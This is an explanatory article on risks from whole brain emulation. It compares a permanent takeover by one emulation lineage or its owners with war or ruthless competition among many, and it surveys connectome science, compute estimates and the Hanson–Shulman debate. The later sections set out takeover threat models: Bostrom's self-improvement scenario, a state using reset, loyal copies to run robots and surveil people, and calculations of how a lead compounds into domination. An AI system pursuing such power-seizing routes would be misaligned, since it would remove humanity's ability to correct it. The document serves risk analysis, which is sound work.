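# Whole brain emulation: takeover by one emulation or conflict among many

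## What a brain emulation is and which two dangers are being compared

A whole brain emulation (or emulation) is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough that the running program thinks and acts as that person would. Nobody has built one. Neuroscientists have mapped the complete wiring of worm and fruit fly nervous systems and have run rough models of both. People who have tried to estimate the work needed for a human emulation say it would take decades.

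Brain emulation interests people who study catastrophic risk because the owner of a mind in software could copy it, speed it up, store it and erase it. Two different disasters might follow. One emulation, or its owner, might use these abilities to seize power permanently. Or many emulations with different owners might fight, or compete in a way that leaves the most ruthless of them in charge. Precautions against either disaster can make the other more likely, so it matters which danger is greater.

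### Emulation and simulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the fullest recent survey of the field, takes its definitions from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation gives the same outputs as its target when it gets the same inputs and starting conditions, by whatever means. An emulation does this by implementing the same internal causes as its target, at some chosen level of biological detail.

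Their illustration is a language model trained on someone's diary, which can convincingly reproduce the diarist's style and opinions. But a diary contains far less information than the diarist's brain, so if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely produce a plausible but made-up answer. An emulation of the diarist would recall the memory or report that there was none.

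This difference also affects the risks. Developers of an ordinary AI try to instil aims through training and then test whether they succeeded. An emulation would start with the ambitions, loyalties and temperament of its original, the person whose brain was scanned. Its makers would choose whom to scan, and they could draw on what is known about how people behave when they gain power.

Nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation must include. Neurons and the synapses between them are the obvious candidates, but glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), hormones and the chemicals that change how whole circuits respond may matter too.

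### From a brain to a running program

Scanning destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically to preserve its structure, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick, and image each section with an electron microscope in enough detail to show single synapses. Software traces every neuron from section to section, and human proofreaders correct the tracing. A newer technique, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue with an absorbent polymer until ordinary light microscopes can image it, and dyes can then be used to show where particular proteins are. Both methods produce a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the images for one human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes).

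To make a connectome run, modellers represent each neuron with equations that convert incoming signals into outgoing ones. These equations contain adjustable values, such as how quickly the neuron recovers after firing, and the connectome helps determine only some of them. The neuroscience writer Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that a connectome gives the number of connections between two neurons but not the exact strength of a synapse, its delay or the electrical properties of the cells. The missing values must come from recordings of living brains, unless someone finds a way to infer function from structure. The values must also change while the model runs, because a brain alters its own wiring as it learns. A model with fixed synapses might hold a short conversation, but it could not form lasting memories of it.

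Engineers then connect the model to a robot or to a simulated body in a virtual environment. They translate sights and sounds into neural signals, and the model's outputs into speech or movement. This also helps test the model, since odd behaviour can reveal biological details missing from it.

### Four abilities that matter for risk

Once one emulation is running, it can be copied without another scan or childhood, but each copy needs compute, meaning processors, memory and time to run on them. A copy starts out identical to the emulation it was made from, but the two diverge as they have different experiences. All the emulations descended from one original, directly or through other copies, form a lineage, which could in principle have more members than any army.

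If the hardware allows an emulation to run at ten times human speed, it could do ten years of planning in one calendar year. How much faster than a human it could run is less clear than popular accounts suggest, because the processors that share a brain model have to keep exchanging signals, and adding more processors does not make that exchange faster.

Saving may be the least familiar of the four. A saved state is a stored snapshot from which an owner can start identical copies. The owner could save an emulation when it is rested and cooperative and begin every working day from that file. He could also try a hundred different arguments on a hundred copies and keep the argument that worked. An emulation with a saved state elsewhere could be restarted after its data centre was bombed, and a thief who copied the file could start copies of the same person.

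Deleting an emulation frees its processors for another. An owner who can save and delete emulations can select personnel brutally, in days rather than generations, by making more copies of those that perform well and deleting the rest. An emulation that expects a near-identical copy to carry on might also sacrifice itself where few human soldiers would.

### Where the work stands

No one has yet recorded the activity of a whole brain, defined as more than 90% of an animal's neurons recorded individually and simultaneously. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the best recordings cover about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in *C. elegans*, a millimetre-long worm with only some 300. Even these recordings last minutes to hours, and most are too slow to catch individual spikes. In mice the record is about a million neurons, roughly 1% of the brain. Human recordings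 come from patients in clinical settings and sample tiny volumes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammalian brains to stay out of reach for the foreseeable future. A human emulation would then depend on inferring function from structure, a problem nobody has solved.

Wiring maps have come further. About ten complete maps of the worm exist. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* covers the entire central nervous system of a male fruit fly, including the nerve cord, which functions like a spinal cord. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* reported that in June 2026 a team led from Harvard and Princeton published another joined map of a fly's brain and nerve cord, with about 160,000 neurons. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, or 0.00007% of the brain. It contains some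 16,000 identified cells, and proofreaders had finished 104 of the neurons when the survey appeared.

The models are cruder than the maps. Worm models crawl in simulated surroundings and reproduce a few basic behaviours. The best-known fly model, which Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, gives every neuron the same electrical properties. It sets the strength of each connection by multiplying a value from the wiring map by a single constant, which they tuned by trial and error. When the model's sugar-sensing neurons are stimulated, activity spreads to the feeding circuits, in reasonable agreement with recordings from real flies. That is impressive for so little tuning. But Schons points out in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that most of the virtual brain was silent during the test. The model also does not fly or learn.

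Some claims in 2026 went well beyond this. In March, the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected a model of a fly brain, with over 125,000 neurons, to a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* also reported the company's plan to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Eon's chief executive posted that the company had "uploaded a fruit fly", which *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* disputed. Eon's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), was more modest and called the fly "very much a work-in-progress". From within the emulation community, Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* asked for agreed criteria of success before anyone makes such announcements.

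Within two weeks, *The digital sphinx* showed why criteria matter. Tuthill (2026), working with Brunton, Abe and Hu, attached a worm's connectome to a fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The result walked very much like a fly, although a worm has no legs and its wiring holds nothing about walking. Lifelike behaviour is therefore poor evidence that a model has the right biology inside. This is a scientific embarrassment for fly models, but it could be worse for a model of a human, which might pass for its original in the laboratory and then behave quite differently once it had copies, speed and power, conditions in which nobody had observed the original.

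There has been one feasibility test at human scale. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University ran a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain, on 14,000 graphics processors. Simulating about five minutes of brain activity took ten hours, 120 times slower than real time, mostly because the processors had to wait for messages from one another. The team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which was far too coarse to show single cells, so the model was not an emulation of his brain.

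### Dates, and the place of AI

With enough funding, Schons expects an accurate model of a fly or larval zebrafish brain in three to eight years, a convincing mouse model in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a first human brain model by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He admits that the human cost estimate could be ten times too low and the date 20 to 50 years too early, which would push it as late as the end of the century. Much depends on the cost of mapping neurons, which has dropped from about $16,500 each for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on small animals. It would have to fall to one cent for a human connectome to cost a billion dollars. The Allen Institute, a neuroscience research centre in Seattle, also estimates "a few decades" for a human brain, but this is hardly an independent estimate, because one of the institute's investigators co-wrote the 2025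 survey and the institute's article quotes Schons.

Schons expects the first human-scale models to be generic, because modellers will have to pool data from many brains. Copying a particular person, including their memories and character, is a later and more speculative step. Both dangers involve copies of particular people.

Most people who have compared these dates with forecasts for AI expect advanced AI to come first. AI could speed up the tracing and modelling, but Schons doubts that it would speed up the whole pipeline nearly as much, because much of the work is slow chemistry on physical tissue. If AI systems already outperform people when the first emulation runs, emulations may add little at a high cost, and both dangers may be small. The comparison therefore assumes that emulations of particular people arrive while human-level minds in software can still shift the balance of power,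 perhaps because AI has stalled or because governments have halted it but allowed emulation to continue.

### The two dangers

Takeover means that one emulation, one lineage of copies or its owners gain control that nobody else can reverse. A project with the only working emulation might copy it onto every processor it can buy or steal, set the copies to improving their own software, and pull further ahead each month. Bostrom has described a similar takeover scenario. The owner, rather than the emulation, might be the one seeking power. Seizing a state has always required the cooperation of soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom may refuse, but an owner with a million copies of one loyal subordinate would need far fewer of them. Takeover is so grave because the aims of one person or a small group would govern everyone else permanently, with no chance to correct a mistake.

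The other danger could arise without a dominant project, if many owners ran many emulations. States or firms might go to war over them, particularly if attacking first made winning much more likely. Even without war, an emulation that copies itself readily, works for almost nothing and takes whatever others fail to defend will leave more copies than a scrupulous one. Aggressiveness, the readiness of an emulation to take resources by force or theft when that is to its advantage, could then spread through the population even though hardly anyone wanted it to. The harm might be a sudden war that kills large numbers of humans, or a gradual change to a world run by the descendants of the worst emulations.

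Bostrom uses the term singleton for a world with a single decision-making body at the top, such as a global dictatorship or a democratic world government. A successful takeover creates a singleton, but a treaty can also create one. A singleton is also the obvious remedy for ruinous competition, because a body with no rivals can forbid wars and limit copying. Keeping the technology within one project prevents competition among many rivals but gives that project a chance to take over, while spreading it widely does the reverse. Each danger can also lead to the other, since fear of a leader's takeover is a reason to attack the leader early, and a war among many can end with one victor.

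In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) were the first to assess these questions together. They tentatively concluded that emulation would be safer if it came early, while processors are slow, and that both the overall risk and the wisdom of publishing the technology depend on whether anyone can keep computers secure.

Which danger is greater depends on seven questions, best taken in this order:

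1. How many emulations could run at first, and of how many people? A few slow copies could hardly overpower anyone, and a single original leaves no rival lineages to fight.
2. Could the first emulation, or its owners, seize power? The answer depends on whether a lead turns into control before competitors catch up.
3. Would copies of one person act as one? A lineage that quarrels with itself is a crowd of rivals already.
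4. Can owners protect their computers from thieves? Stolen processors house more copies, and a stolen saved state is a stolen workforce, so weak security could feed either danger.
5. Would rival emulations go to war? A crowd is much less alarming if trade pays better than attack.
6. Which emulations would competition multiply? Without a war, this decides what sort of minds end up running things.
7. Should developers release emulation code and brain scans? Release affects the number of rivals more directly than any other choice, and whether more rivals would help depends on the six answers before it.

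## Estimate how many emulations could run at first and whose minds they would be

An emulation needs a computer able to run it, a scan of somebody's brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. Whichever of these comes last largely determines how many emulations can run in the first months.

How many emulations could run at first depends on whether computers, neuroscience or scanning is ready last. If computers are last, the first emulation will start on the first machine that can barely hold it, and a second will have to wait for another such machine. If computers have been good enough for twenty years when a neuroscientist works out how synapses change during learning, existing data centres could run emulations straight away, perhaps thousands of them. Hardware overhang is the computing power, beyond what one emulation needs, that already exists when the first emulation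 works. There may also be an overhang if scanning comes last, but the first person scanned will be the only person available to copy.

The reasoning comes from a debate about AI. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined a popular forecast that human-level AI will probably exist before 2060, because processing power beyond that of the human brain will become cheap within a few decades and programmers will probably write software of human ability within two decades after that. Hardware keeps improving while the software is being written. If computing power per dollar doubles every *d* years, and the software arrives *D* years after the hardware became good enough, then a budget that would once have paid for one copy pays for 2^(*D*/*d*) copies. With doubling every two years, a delay of 20 years gives about 1,000 copies and one of 30 years gives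 about 33,000. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), his summary of the talk, Sandberg therefore describes an early arrival as likely to be slower and more predictable than a late one.

For emulation, scanning and neuroscience take the place of the missing software.

### Sandberg's model of the three obstacles

In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) tried to estimate which obstacle would be overcome last. A Monte Carlo model picks a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the result, and repeats this many times to show how the results vary.

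He first drew the level of biological detail an emulation needs from a bell curve centred on the detailed electrical behaviour of neurons. This level determines the computing power required, *C*. He then drew a hardware budget, *B*, between a million and a billion dollars, and a curve for *M*(*t*), the computing power that a dollar buys in year *t*. The curves are based on historical data and eventually level off because physics limits how fast computers can get. Hardware is ready in the first year when *M*(*t*) × *B* reaches *C*.

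For the other two obstacles he had less to go on. Serious scanning research starts at some point in the next 30 years and takes about ten years, give or take ten, by analogy with the Human Genome Project. Neuroscience starts at the same time but has a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years. Emulation arrives when the slowest of the three is finished:

*T* = max(*T*hardware, *T*scanning, *T*neuroscience)

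In a fifth of the 100,000 scenarios Sandberg ran, computers never became good enough for emulation. Emulation arrived before 2064 in half of the rest, and before 2040 in only 2.4%. Hardware was the last obstacle in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

These shares are not robust, because switching between two plausible datasets changes which obstacle is most likely to come last. When Sandberg used an older series of computer performance, compiled by the economist William Nordhaus, hardware came last in only 32% of cases, scanning in 17% and neuroscience in 51%. When he let computing power grow exponentially without levelling off, hardware usually came last again, and the median date moved to 2115. The exponential curves are slower than the others for most of this century because they follow the long-run trend and don't capture the speed-up after 2000.

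The 8% chance that scanning is the last technology to arrive looks too low. Sandberg set a budget for hardware but left out the cost of scanning, and at the prices Schons expects, scanning could easily come last.

Sandberg measured overhang as the number of emulations that a million dollars' worth of hardware could run when emulation first becomes possible. If hardware is the last technology to be ready, this number lies between 0.001 and 1, because he assumed that the project could afford exactly one emulation on a budget of between a million and a billion dollars. If scanning or neuroscience is last, the number has no such upper limit. The half of the scenarios whose results clustered most closely stayed below 1,000 emulations per million dollars, but the top quarter reached several billion and the top tenth reached 10¹⁶, which is more than a million emulations for every person now alive.

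That last number is too unreliable to plan around because it comes from the most optimistic projections for future computers, some of which are physically absurd. Sandberg's 90% range for the computing power a dollar buys in 2100 extends to 3 × 10⁴⁶ MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Even if each instruction handled only one bit, that would be about 300 times the theoretical limit he cites for a whole kilogram of matter. Sandberg doubts the extreme scenarios, describes the inputs as his guesses, and asks readers to take the predictions with "a great deal of salt".

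The distinction is still useful because it affects how much warning people would get. If hardware is the last obstacle, developers will emulate smaller animals first, and people will see human emulation coming for years. A breakthrough in neuroscience could come suddenly, after decades of little apparent progress, when governments had stopped watching the field.

### What one emulation would need

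The 2008 roadmap estimated that a human emulation would need between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ operations a second. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the computing requirements of two reference models, but do not claim to have narrowed this range. The more detailed model divides each neuron into five electrical compartments and lets synapses briefly weaken or strengthen with use.

A model of this kind updates every neuron and synapse 10,000 times per simulated second. Each synapse takes about eight operations per update, so 170 trillion synapses require 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per simulated second. The neurons add only about 2%.

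Zanichelli and colleagues compare this load with xAI's Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips with a theoretical peak of over 10²⁰ operations a second. This comparison overstates how much brain emulation the cluster could run, because an H100 reaches its peak only on dense matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI training. Brain models consist of sparse, irregular messages, so the relevant figure is the chip's ordinary arithmetic speed of about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations a second. At that speed, the richer model needs some 200,000 H100s, twice as many as Colossus has.

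Human neurons typically fire between 0.5 and 4 times a second, so nearly all of those synapse updates change nothing. An event-driven program would need far fewer operations because it updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it. If it still updates every neuron at every step, the saving cannot exceed a factor of about 47, because the neurons alone need 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second on the component figures above. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a saving of several orders of magnitude even with those neuron updates, which is too high for the human brain on these figures.

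Even a factor of 47 would make memory the main constraint. The running model has to keep the state of every synapse, including inactive ones, in memory it can access immediately. At 16 bytes per synapse, that takes 2.7 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). An emulation that forms lasting memories, which neither reference model can do, might need 32 bytes per synapse, or 5.4 petabytes. Storing most of the values at lower precision would reduce the larger figure to about 3.5 petabytes, or some 44,000 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Getting down to 20,000 chips would mean discarding roughly the weakest half of the synapses, and getting down to 10,000 would mean discarding about three quarters. Nobody has shown that a model of a person could lose that many synapses and still behave like the person.

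A working range of 10,000 to 40,000 H100-class processors per emulation is therefore somewhat optimistic, and so is the synapse count. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 164 trillion synapses for the neocortex alone, but estimates for the whole brain go up to 1,000 trillion, which would require about six times as much memory.

If an H100 rents for about $2 an hour, running an emulation on 20,000 of them costs $40,000 an hour, and the full range is $20,000 to $80,000. A senior professional might cost $200 an hour, so nobody would run an emulation at these prices to save on wages.

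An emulation could probably run at up to about five times human speed. Each step of the model covers a tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, so at that speed the hardware has 20 microseconds to complete a step. With 20,000 chips, each chip simulates 4.3 million neurons and takes about 11 microseconds to update them, which leaves nine for the chips to exchange signals. At ten times human speed, each step would have to finish in ten microseconds, less than the update alone takes. Adding chips would shorten the update but not the exchange of signals.

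Actual runs have been far slower than five times real time. At its fastest, the Fudan model ran 65 times slower than real time, although it had simpler neurons and fewer than 50 trillion synapses. An earlier Japanese model of the cerebellum had only 5.4 trillion synapses and ran 578 times slower than real time on one of the largest supercomputers of its day. Reaching five times real time would require a several-hundredfold improvement on the fastest run so far at this scale, so that speed is better treated as an upper limit than as a forecast.

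If the world's AI chips have the combined computing power of about 40 million H100s, a plausible figure for the end of 2026, all of them could run about 2,000 emulations, and one per cent of them could run about 20.

### An example programme

What follows uses the example of a hypothetical programme that owns 200,000 processors, has scanned three people, and is six months ahead of a rival. The numbers are invented, though a large AI company could obtain that many processors.

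In the early case, each emulation needs 20,000 processors, so the programme can run ten. That number of processors is set by how much memory an emulation needs, not by its speed, so running emulations slowly would not make room for more. During the six-month lead, ten emulations do five person-years of work at human speed, or 25 at five times human speed.

In the late case, chips and models have improved until an emulation needs only 20 processors. The same building now holds 10,000. If processing has replaced memory as the limit, the owner has to choose between more copies and faster ones:

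| Copies running | Speed relative to a human | Time each copy lives through in six months | Total work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 6 months | 5,000 person-years |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5 years | 5,000 person-years |
| 100 | 100 | 50 years | 5,000 person-years |

The total is the same in each row, but each row suits different work. Ten thousand copies can check ten thousand pieces of software at once, but a single fast emulation is more useful for a proof in which every step depends on the one before. A fast emulation also spends much of its time waiting. If a laboratory experiment takes six weeks, a copy running at a hundred times human speed waits more than eleven years of its own time for the result.

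The bottom row may never be possible, because at a hundred times human speed each step has to finish in one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to travel between two machines. Zanichelli and colleagues report that, every two years over the past two decades, peak processing speed tripled while the rate at which chips exchange data grew by a factor of only 1.4. If networks keep improving more slowly than processors, a long wait for the first emulation will increase the number of copies that can run more than it increases their speed.

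### Ten thousand copies of three people

If a programme has scanned only three people, its ten thousand emulations will have three sets of memories and three temperaments between them, at least until experience changes them. It is a common mistake to expect such a group to have the factions and disagreements that would keep any one resident of a town that size from taking charge.

A better count weights each original by the share of computing power that its copies use. Political scientists have a formula for the effective number of parties in a parliament, which serves here as well. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares, then

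*N* = 1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₙ²)

Three originals with equal shares make three parties. Suppose instead that one of the three is the best engineer, and the owner gives her copies 80% of the processors and the other two lineages 10% each. The squares of the shares are 0.64, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to 0.66, so *N* is about 1.5. *N* is the same in the early case, with eight copies of her and one of each of the others, as in the late case, with 8,000 copies of her.

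Shares have to be measured by processors used rather than by number of emulations, since one emulation running at ten times human speed does as much work as ten running at human speed.

The formula can also count parties by owner. All three lineages in the example belong to one programme, so they count as one party. If the rival catches up with the same amount of hardware and divides it in the same way among three originals of its own, the formula gives two parties by owner and about three by lineage. Which count matters depends on whether emulations obey their owners and whether copies of one person stay united, and neither is certain. The formula also does not measure what a small party can do with its share. A lineage with 1% of the processors barely changes *N*, even if it holds the password to all the others.

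Scanning costs are the main reason to expect few originals. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, twenty of the fastest electron microscopes would need about four years to image a mouse brain. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so imaging one in the same time would take 48,000 microscopes. They would cost $0.5 million to $10 million each, or $24 billion to $480 billion in total, before maintenance.

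Expansion microscopy should be much cheaper. The best published version images a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in six and a half hours. At that speed, scanning a human brain in a year would take roughly 900,000 microscopes. That version used an ordinary laboratory microscope, and much faster optics exist, but nobody has yet combined them with the same chemistry at the necessary resolution. If doing so reduced the number of microscopes to 16,000, at about $200,000 each, the equipment for a one-year scan would cost around $3 billion.

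An extra copy needs no scan. $3 billion would keep one more copy running for about eight and a half years in the early case, and for about 8,500 years in the late case, when the processors for one emulation cost $40 an hour. An owner who wants more workers will nearly always copy someone already scanned.

Scanning a second brain would cost much less than scanning the first, because most of the $3 billion goes on equipment that can be reused. If the microscopes last four years and scan one brain a year, the programme ends up with four originals for not much more than the price of one. A government that wanted variety could probably have a few dozen originals, which is still far fewer than ten thousand.

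### Earlier arrival, and scanning before understanding

Eckersley and Sandberg argued for early emulation on the grounds that slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They also claimed, with less confidence, that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may be safer, because more emulations could then exist at the start.

The example programme shows why the first claim is attractive. In the early case it starts with ten emulations and adds more as chips improve, while in the late case it has 10,000 in the first week. Memory in the largest supercomputers grew about 540-fold between 2004 and 2024. At that rate, going from ten emulations to 10,000 would take about 22 years, long enough to pass laws and find out how emulations behave.

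The hardware overhang is what makes an arrival abrupt, though, and the date matters only because it can change the size of the overhang. If hardware is the last obstacle, the first emulation will be alone on its machine whether it arrives in 2040 or 2100. Delay adds to the danger when computers are already good enough and scanning or neuroscience is delaying emulation. Anyone who accepts the claim should therefore want faster progress in scanning and neuroscience, but has no reason to want faster chips.

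Even if emulation arrives early, the number of emulations might grow less gradually than it seems, because the programme could acquire more chips instead of waiting for better ones. AI companies have already built a very large stock, so moving from ten emulations to 2,000 would take money or a government order rather than twenty years of engineering. This was less of a concern in 2014, when Sandberg's model capped the hardware budget at a billion dollars.

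The other reason is that the first emulation will probably be wasteful. Its makers will copy biological detail that they do not understand, because they cannot tell what they could leave out. Once the emulation works, they can start removing detail and see whether the person changes. The low end of the roadmap's range, 10¹⁵ operations a second, is about 1/14,000 of what the richer reference model requires. Nobody knows whether an emulation could shrink that far, and memory requirements might stop the reduction much sooner. But even a tenfold saving would let the programme run a hundred emulations instead of ten on the same processors, so an early emulation's inefficiency may create an overhang.

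So the first claim holds up as a tendency, and a fairly weak one if chips are plentiful.

The second claim depends on scans accumulating before anyone can run them. If technicians have scanned fifty people before neuroscientists learn how to run a scan, emulations of all fifty can start together. If the neuroscience is ready first, the first person scanned will initially be the only one emulated, and Sandberg noted that such cases might lead to many emulations based on few brains. A larger first group gives any one person a smaller share of the power, provided that its members' emulations are run.

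It is hard to see who would pay for the fifty scans. Each would cost billions of dollars and destroy a brain, and nobody could be sure that the scan had captured the right information. If a receptor protein that the technicians had not stained for later turned out to matter, all fifty would be useless. A sensible project would wait to scan human brains until it had emulated a mouse, and by then the neuroscience would be well advanced.

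Storing the scans is also a problem. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the world's digital storage in 2025 at about 16 zettabytes, enough for the uncompressed images of five to eight human brains. Compression can already shrink such images 128-fold while preserving the wiring, but it discards other detail. People who scan brains before they understand them are least able to judge which details they can discard.

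The two claims are also in tension. If scanning runs ahead of neuroscience, neuroscience is the last obstacle, and Sandberg's model links a late breakthrough in neuroscience with sudden arrival and a large overhang of spare computing capacity. Fifty originals might start together, but with little warning and thousands of processors' worth of spare capacity. Whether that is better than one original on a slow machine depends on how much protection the extra originals provide.

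Scanning more people may add few effective parties, because the owner still decides who gets the processors. Suppose the example programme had scanned twenty people instead of three. Equal shares would make twenty effective parties. If the owner still gave 80% of the processors to copies of the best engineer and divided the rest equally among the other nineteen, there would be about 1.6 effective parties.

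## Test whether the first emulation, or its owners, could seize power

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, took only two paragraphs to describe how one emulation might take over the world. His scenario has five steps:

1. Someone emulates a human brain before anyone has built human-level AI.
2. The emulation becomes more capable because it runs faster, gets more computing power, or has a more streamlined design.
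3. Beyond a certain point it can work out how to improve itself, and each version is better than the last at designing the next.
4. This happens so suddenly that one emulation reaches superhuman intelligence while everybody else stays at a roughly human level.
5. It invents powerful technologies and, if it wants no competitors, prevents anyone else from becoming an emulation.

The world might then reflect the preferences of one selfish person. Bostrom gave no separate probability for this scenario. If each step had a 60% chance, given the steps before it, the whole sequence would have about an 8% chance. But an owner with enough emulations of ordinary ability might be able to seize power without any of them becoming superhuman, so doubts about self-improvement do not rule out a takeover.

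To seize power, a project would need what Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) summarises his reasons for thinking one project might get it. In his historical examples, leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead. The faster the technology improves, the larger the gap in ability a given head start produces. If progress is accelerating, a project that started only slightly behind may be far weaker when the leader finishes.

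The advantage depends on what rivals can do at the time. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before anyone else and did not rule the world. Readers of Grace's summary disagreed about whether it could have. One thought it might have, by bombing Soviet cities in the first year and building more bombs while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its army and most of its factories to Germany, and would probably have overrun the rest of Europe.

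### What Hanson and Shulman disagreed about

On 22 November 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Carl Shulman debated on the blog Overcoming Bias what an emulation project could do with a lead over its rivals. In *Emulations Go Foom* ("foom" is slang for explosive self-improvement), Hanson (2008) imagined a commercial race in which dozens of groups would try to build an emulation once an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. He thought the winner would be at most about a year ahead, because he could not imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, and rivals using a similar method would not have to start again.

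The leader would then try to make its emulation cheaper by leaving out biological detail while checking that the emulated person stayed sane. Hanson expected several orders of magnitude of savings to come easily, and the rest to come slowly from many small improvements. Meanwhile, information would leak, and the first project to succeed might not be the first to sell emulations or make them very cheap. The leader could earn trillions of dollars, and a leading nation might become as dominant as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution. But Hanson found it hard to see how anyone could get far enough ahead to take over the world unless there was a strong world government or a powerful cartel.

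Shulman's reply, *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, focused on the moment when an emulation costs less to run than it could earn. From then on, the project can copy one of its own engineers for less than it would cost to hire another. The copy already knows the project's design, and if it can run fast, it can learn a new field before a human recruit has settled in. A shortage of hardware, rather than of experts, then limits research. Shulman thought a government could relieve that shortage by giving the project much of the country's data-centre capacity, which would let millions of copies start work at once.

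In the comments, he described how this might end. A state scans only able and loyal people, tests their copies exhaustively, and regularly resets them to saved versions. Some copies control military robots and watch the population, while others improve the emulations. The state then extends its control to the rest of the planet.

Hanson called Shulman's argument a basic economic confusion. He argued that if a customer would pay $200 for an hour of emulated work, using that hour for research costs the project $200, however little the hour costs to produce. A rival with money can pay for research too. Shulman answered that the rival can't buy emulated researchers if the leader isn't selling any. The economist James Miller added that a rival with good long-term prospects could borrow as much as it needed. Shulman agreed, provided that courts and governments protected loans and property, but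 he doubted that creditors could make a successful project pay its debts.

Hanson's argument works once emulated labour is on the market. A takeover would probably happen before that, while the leader still had a monopoly and its rivals had to compete for a limited number of human experts. But keeping the monopoly would mean giving up a lot of revenue, which few companies would do. In the late case of the invented example, where the programme runs 10,000 emulations, selling their work at $200 an hour would bring in almost $9 billion over six months if they worked around the clock and prices held up.

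A state that owned the first emulation might be able to seize power. Much of the disagreement between Hanson and Shulman comes from who they imagined in charge. Hanson assumed that investors would choose people to scan for their sanity and earning power. Shulman called this "a big if" and very much doubted that an American or Chinese president who understood the technology would leave it in private hands. Shulman's assumption seems more realistic for a project that costs tens of billions of dollars and takes decades, because governments would have plenty of time to notice it.

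### What a six-month lead is worth

If a project's capacity doubles every *T* months, and it is *L* months ahead of a rival following the same path, its capacity is 2^(*L*/*T*) times the rival's. Capacity here means the amount of emulated work the project can do, whether it grows through more chips or better software. For the example programme, which is six months ahead, everything depends on the doubling time:

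| Capacity doubles every | Growth in six months | Early case, starting with 10 emulations | Late case, starting with 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 64-fold | 640 | 640,000 |
| Three months | 4-fold | 40 | 40,000 |
| Year | 1.4-fold | 14 | 14,000 |

Even with the fastest growth, the early programme would have only as many minds as a large research institute. It could not reach that size just by buying chips, since 640 emulations at 20,000 processors each would need 12.8 million processors, nearly a third of the world's estimated stock. In the late case, there would be 640,000 emulations, about half the number of people on active duty in the American armed forces, but none would have a body.

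The programme's 200,000 processors are about 0.5% of the world's roughly 40 million. To match the computing power of everyone else combined, it would have to increase its capacity about 200-fold. Doing so in six months would take 7.6 doublings, or one every 24 days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a guest contribution to Grace's post, estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely. To achieve it in six months, the team would have to double its productivity every two weeks.

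One reader found this standard too strict, because a project that controlled the armed forces would not need to control half the economy. Christiano replied that war requires a lot of people and equipment, and that a suddenly rich firm is more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with taking other people's. His reply is reassuring if the leader is a firm, but less so if it is a government, which already has an army.

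A lead is also temporary. While both projects double every month, the leader stays 64 times ahead, but if it runs out of improvements, the rival catches up six months later. The leader has to turn its advantage into something lasting before then, such as control of a government or of the machines its rivals need.

Shulman's reply to Hanson included a simple model of what determines the doubling time. Let *s* be the number of researcher-years that people and emulations have spent improving emulation design, *h* the amount of hardware, and *e* the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

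d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*(*s*)

As knowledge accumulates, the same hardware can run more researchers, and they learn faster. Whether this feedback leads to explosive growth or fades depends on how much *e* rises as *s* grows.

Suppose that the example programme had spent 5,000 researcher-years on design before its first success, another invented number, equal to 1,000 people working for five years. In the late case, its 10,000 emulations double that total in the first six months even if they never become more efficient. If efficiency rises in proportion to knowledge, the programme can run 2.7 times as many emulations after six months, and the number doubles about every four months. If efficiency rises only with the square root of knowledge, the number grows 1.5-fold in six months, and the first doubling takes a year and the second takes two. If efficiency rises with the square of knowledge, the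 formula reaches infinity at six months, which means that the physical limits of the hardware would stop the growth before a lack of ideas did.

Nobody knows which of these is closest. Hanson expects easy savings followed by hard ones, which suggests rapid growth that soon slows down. But in Shulman's equation, ten times the hardware makes everything happen ten times faster. Starting with 100,000 emulations, even the square-root version gives a sixfold increase in six months. A leader that can commandeer data centres therefore has much better prospects than one that must rely on clever software.

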